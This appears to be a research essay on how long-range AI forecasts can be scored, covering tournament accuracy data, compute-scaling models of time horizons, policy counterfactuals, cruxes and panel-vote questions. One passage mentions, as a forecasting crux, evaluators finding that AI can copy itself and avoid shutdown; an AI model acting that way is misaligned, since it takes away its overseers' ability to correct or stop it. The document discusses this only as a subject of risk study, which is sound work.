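Nobody can look up the rate of algorithmic progress, so the tournament asked a question it could resolve, which was how much training efficiency would improve on AlexNet's task. OpenAI had last updated the figure in May 2019, and a team noted that the public leaderboard had received no submissions. Some of the lowest forecasts assumed that nobody would work on the problem any more. Those forecasts were reasonable answers to the question, but they don't show how fast language models were becoming more efficient, which is the rate the Direct Approach requires.

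The forecasters' own estimates were even further from the model's output. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. For the experts, the figures were 65% and 16%. Even perfect forecasts of training costs therefore wouldn't resolve most of the superforecasters' disagreement with the model, which must lie in its other inputs or its structure, including the assumption that enough effective compute produces transformative AI.

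## What scores on observable outcomes leave undecided

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2070 or 2100, so people deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust tend to look at forecasters' accuracy on nearer questions. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a way to check whether that helps. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

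This finding relates people's short-run accuracy to their beliefs, not to their long-run accuracy, which nobody can measure until the long run is over. The tournament could also have missed a modest relationship between skill and worry. With 169 participants, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and 38 questions measure a person's skill imperfectly. If half the variation in scores was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear in the data as about 0.14. Most participants were far more accurate than the public, and a relationship is harder to detect when skill varies little. Someone who is good at forecasting the price of hydrogen may also have no special insight into AI.

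Epoch AI made a similar comparison for AI alone, using the AI Digest survey for 2025. It compared respondents who expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected this later. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. The difference was not significant (p = 0.39). Based on that p-value, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 in favour of the second group to 0.09 in favour of the first.

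Neither group was much better than the other at forecasting 2025, but we can't use one year's benchmarks to judge between their views of the next twenty years. Suppose one group expects a score of 45% next year and the other expects 35%, each with a standard deviation of 15 points. A result of 40% would favour neither. Even a result of 55% would favour the first group by only about 2 to 1.

Evaluators who judge a forecaster's model of AI progress by its parameters, rather than by the forecaster's track record, still have to assume that the near term is a good guide to 2070, because a fitted growth rate comes from the same few years of data. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) attributes the difficulty to the subject itself, since feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Evaluators can at least score forecasts over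 increasingly long periods. The tournament's answers for 2030 will show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

### One number in many places

Defenders of parameters have a better example in the gravitational constant. In Newton's law, the force between two masses is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

and $G$ is the same for lead balls in a laboratory as for planets. Physicists find it hard to measure accurately. *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* (2023) deals with the errors in different determinations of it, an exercise that makes sense only if every experiment is after the same number.

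Scores on one kind of forecast can leave the value of a model parameter undecided. A planet's orbit depends on the gravitational constant $G$ multiplied by the mass of the Sun, so an astronomer who set $G$ 10% too high and the Sun's mass about 9% too low would make the same planetary predictions as one who had both values right. No number of planetary forecasts could reveal the mistake. An experiment measuring the attraction between lead balls of known mass could, because that attraction depends on $G$ but not on the Sun's mass.

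In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) plotted the logarithm of time horizon against the logarithm of training compute for two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. A single slope for both families, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, accounted for 91% of the variation that the levels alone left unexplained. Adjusting for the uneven balance between model size and training data raised this to 95%.

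A slope that holds across two developers' methods is more like $G$ than METR's doubling time is, since the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. The evidence is still thin, and Whitfill and his co-authors don't regard it as decisive. The comparison has only 30 data points, they inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores, and the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models.

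An evaluator can still test shared parameters by scoring forecasts. A forecaster could estimate the slope from Llama and use it to predict the horizons of a third family before anyone measured them. If the slope carries over, those forecasts should beat those of someone who starts afresh with each family. But the evaluator needs to ask about several families. If the questions cover only METR's record, a forecaster earns no credit for a parameter that also works elsewhere, just as a forecaster asked only about planets earns none for the right value of $G$.

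### What a limit on computing power would do

Forecasters need parameters most when someone wants to know what a new policy would change. Suppose AI companies' computing power has doubled twice a year and the record time horizon has doubled three times a year. Three forecasters predict the horizon equally well but have different theories of why it grows. Then, when the horizon is 40 hours, governments agree to limit the growth of computing power to one doubling a year.

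| Theory of growth | Doublings a year before the limit | Doublings a year after it | Horizon one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues whatever happens to compute | 3 | 3 | 320 hours |
| Half of the growth comes from compute | 3 | 2.25 | 190 hours |
| All of the growth comes from compute | 3 | 1.5 | 113 hours |

Until the limit is imposed, the three theories make identical forecasts and get identical scores under any scoring rule. More years of data wouldn't show which is right, because compute rises as time passes. Yet a government deciding whether to impose the limit needs to know.

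Whitfill and colleagues defend a version of the last theory. In their model, the horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms $A$, and algorithms improve as companies spend compute $E$ on experiments:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If $\beta$ is positive, each further improvement in algorithms is harder to find. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithms therefore settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of compute. If the horizon is also a power of effective compute, with exponent $\gamma$, and if training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total, then

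$$\text{growth of } Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) \times \text{growth of total compute}$$

The multiplier is constant, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the multiplier from OpenAI's history and applied it to the company's own spending projections, which imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI with a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the date implied by the plain trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the growth has to happen after the slowdown.

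The result depends on the assumption that experimental compute, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out AI speeding up AI research without a matching increase in hardware. METR's recent estimate that AI was causing most of the acceleration at Anthropic would count against it, though the estimate is very uncertain. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to the model in an appendix, the main result holds if growth in research labour slows along with growth in compute. Otherwise, growth in the horizon slows less.

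All three theories make predictions about observable horizons, and the limit would soon show which was best, as a follower of Geisser, who preferred predictions to parameters, could point out. But a government would have to decide on the limit before it could score those predictions. Until then, its evidence would have to come from cases where compute varied for other reasons, such as the different sizes of Llama and Qwen. It would have to judge the causal model partly on that evidence and partly on whether the model's assumptions were plausible. So the advocates of parameters are right, at least about the forecasts that policymakers need most.

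### Agreeing about benchmarks but not about what they mean

People can also forecast the same benchmark scores and still expect very different futures. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has publicly argued that human-level AI is decades away. A crucial difference between them is how well they think benchmarks measure progress towards AI that can do every job. If two people give the same probability to every possible benchmark score, their log scores will always be equal, and no benchmark result will give a reader reason to prefer one over the other.

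Benchmark tasks differ from real work. The tasks in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom run in parallel, while research at an AI company involves huge codebases and much messier goals.

Economists have a similar disagreement. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked economists to forecast the American economy, both overall and in particular scenarios. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, but a quarter of them put it at 6.7% or lower and a quarter at 20% or higher. Their median forecast for economic growth was about 2.5% a year overall and 3.5% a year by 2050 in the rapid scenario.

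With those medians, the pace of AI progress hardly affects the forecast. If the rapid scenario adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% adds only 0.13 points to expected growth. Karger and colleagues split up the variance in the economists' long-run forecasts and found that most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, not how soon it would arrive.

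Evaluators can ask about the economy as well as benchmarks. If Lifland and Erdil disagree about how soon high scores lead to automated work, their forecasts for some measure of automated work should differ well before either expects human-level AI. The 2025 survey had only one question close to this, on AI companies' revenue, and better ones would take more effort to find. Epoch AI suggests that revenue was higher than people with either short or long timelines would have predicted.

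### Searching for questions that divide the camps

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people to look for such questions about the risk of an existential catastrophe. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI. They were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

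The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but the sceptics' arguments had little to do with the drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

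Ordinary scoring could never settle this disagreement, because an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, and nobody could record that it had happened. The institute therefore asked for *cruxes*, events that people could check by 2030 and that would change participants' estimates for 2100 as much as possible.

Participants estimated how likely each crux was to happen and what their forecast would be if it did or didn't. The institute describes a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, must be 25%, because nobody can coherently expect to change their mind in a known direction. At least half the participants in each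 group had a crux about this informative or better. The institute says such a crux is 5% to 10% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute points out that probably no question would close most of the gap, since people who knew of one would already disagree less.

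Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, the subjects that platforms and panels ask about most, seemed unlikely to change participants' minds much. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But they disagreed about what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

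Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. The answers will show which group understood AI better over seven years, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in the same group's estimates for 2100. The institute has also tried *conditional trees*, a method described in one of its reports, which uses interviews with experts to generate informative near-term questions about AI risk. Both approaches improve the choice of questions, but someone still has to decide what an answer in 2030 implies about 2100.

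### Forecasts that depend on a condition

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. An evaluator can score it in the usual way if the condition comes true but must void it otherwise, so the most interesting forecasts may never get a score. The average economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, so by their own estimate, their forecasts for that scenario have an 86% chance of never being scored.

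Evaluators can still check whether a forecaster's conditional forecasts are consistent with their overall forecasts. A forecaster who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance, and is sure that growth would then exceed 4%, can't give only a 10% chance to growth above 3% overall. Depending on the question, between 11% and 21% of the economists gave forecasts that were incoherent in roughly this way.

A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead a policymaker. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, uses the example of an election. If the Democrats win in 2026, the economy may well be bad in 2027, but perhaps only because a bad economy helped them win. A limit on AI training could have the same problem, since governments would be more likely to impose one if AI was advancing quickly. In this invented example, fast and slow progress are equally likely:

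| Underlying progress | Chance of a limit | Chance of a 1,000-hour horizon with the limit | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The government limit on AI makes a 1,000-hour horizon less likely whether progress is fast or slow. Imposing it regardless of progress would cut the chance from 55% to 35%. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would give a 53% chance if governments impose a limit and only 42% if they don't, because a limit is a sign of fast progress. A reader who took the difference between these two forecasts as the effect of the policy would wrongly conclude that limiting AI speeds up its progress.

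The solution is to ask about fast and slow progress separately, as in the table. Alexander notes that ten such yes-or-no variables would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but perhaps not for AI forecasting systems. The forecaster also has to include the variables that matter. Nobody can replay 2028 with and without a limit to check, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe the effect.

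### Predicting what other people will say

Organisers can also score forecasts about the distant future immediately by asking participants to predict other people's answers, a method called *reciprocal* or *intersubjective* scoring. For example, an organiser could ask participants to predict superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100, then collect the superforecasters' answers and score everyone. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who do well at this also tend to be accurate on short-range questions, but it is unclear whether the same holds for long-range ones.

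The method's weakness is that a participant can win by giving an answer they don't believe. Someone who puts the risk at 20% but has to predict the estimate of a group of sceptics who put it at 0.12% should answer 0.12%. The score then measures how well the participant knows the sceptics, and if the whole group is wrong, the participants who predict its mistake will score best.

A panel's verdict can also replace a measurement, as LEAP's does on whether AGI exists. METR (2025) describes a pilot survey on whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, measured by growth in effective compute. The survey's definition relied on a hypothetical panel of experts who would compare the economic value of AI models. Experts gave the speed-up a median chance of 20% and superforecasters 8%, but scoring those forecasts would require convening such a panel or finding a substitute.

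LEAP made an early mistake on a question of this kind by publishing predicted vote shares as probabilities. Its first report originally gave the average expert's probability of rapid AI progress by 2030 as 23%, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. titotal, the critic of the AI 2027 timelines model, explained that LEAP had mixed up three questions with different correct answers.

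A forecaster might think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They might also think there is a 90% chance that most panelists would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and a 20% chance if it wasn't. To answer the survey's question, they also need to predict the number of votes. In titotal's example, 49 of 57 panelists would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and 13 would if it wasn't.

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
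|---|---|---|
| Will progress be rapid? | – | 23% |
| Will most panelists say it was? | 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 | 36% |
| What share of panelists will say it was? | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) / 57 | 37% |

The last answer, which titotal's post rounds down to 35%, is the best one under squared error, which the institute used. Under absolute error, the best answer is the more likely of the two vote counts, 13 out of 57. So even a forecaster who reasoned perfectly could give different answers without changing their view of AI.

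The panelists probably didn't all reason this way. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The institute corrected the report, which now describes 23% as the average prediction of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid". That description is accurate, but we can't tell from it which question each respondent had in mind.

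Ezra Karger, one of the institute's researchers, defended asking about the panel. He argued that people may never agree on whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count votes, and even an expert who will always choose "rapid" can usefully predict the other votes. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the error didn't invalidate the rest of the report but replied that one number can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. Someone who expects panelists to vote at random could give the same answer as someone who trusts them completely. The proposed solution was to ask directly for the probability of rapid progress, even though nobody can score the answer, and then ask scorable questions about the panel.

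LEAP worded its spring 2026 question about AGI more clearly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, panelists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The experts' median year was 2050, but that assumes the panel agrees before 2100, to which they gave a median probability of 80%. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date by which agreement is more likely than not to about 2057. That date is still a forecast of a vote, and an expert who expects AGI in 2045 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it could give the same one.
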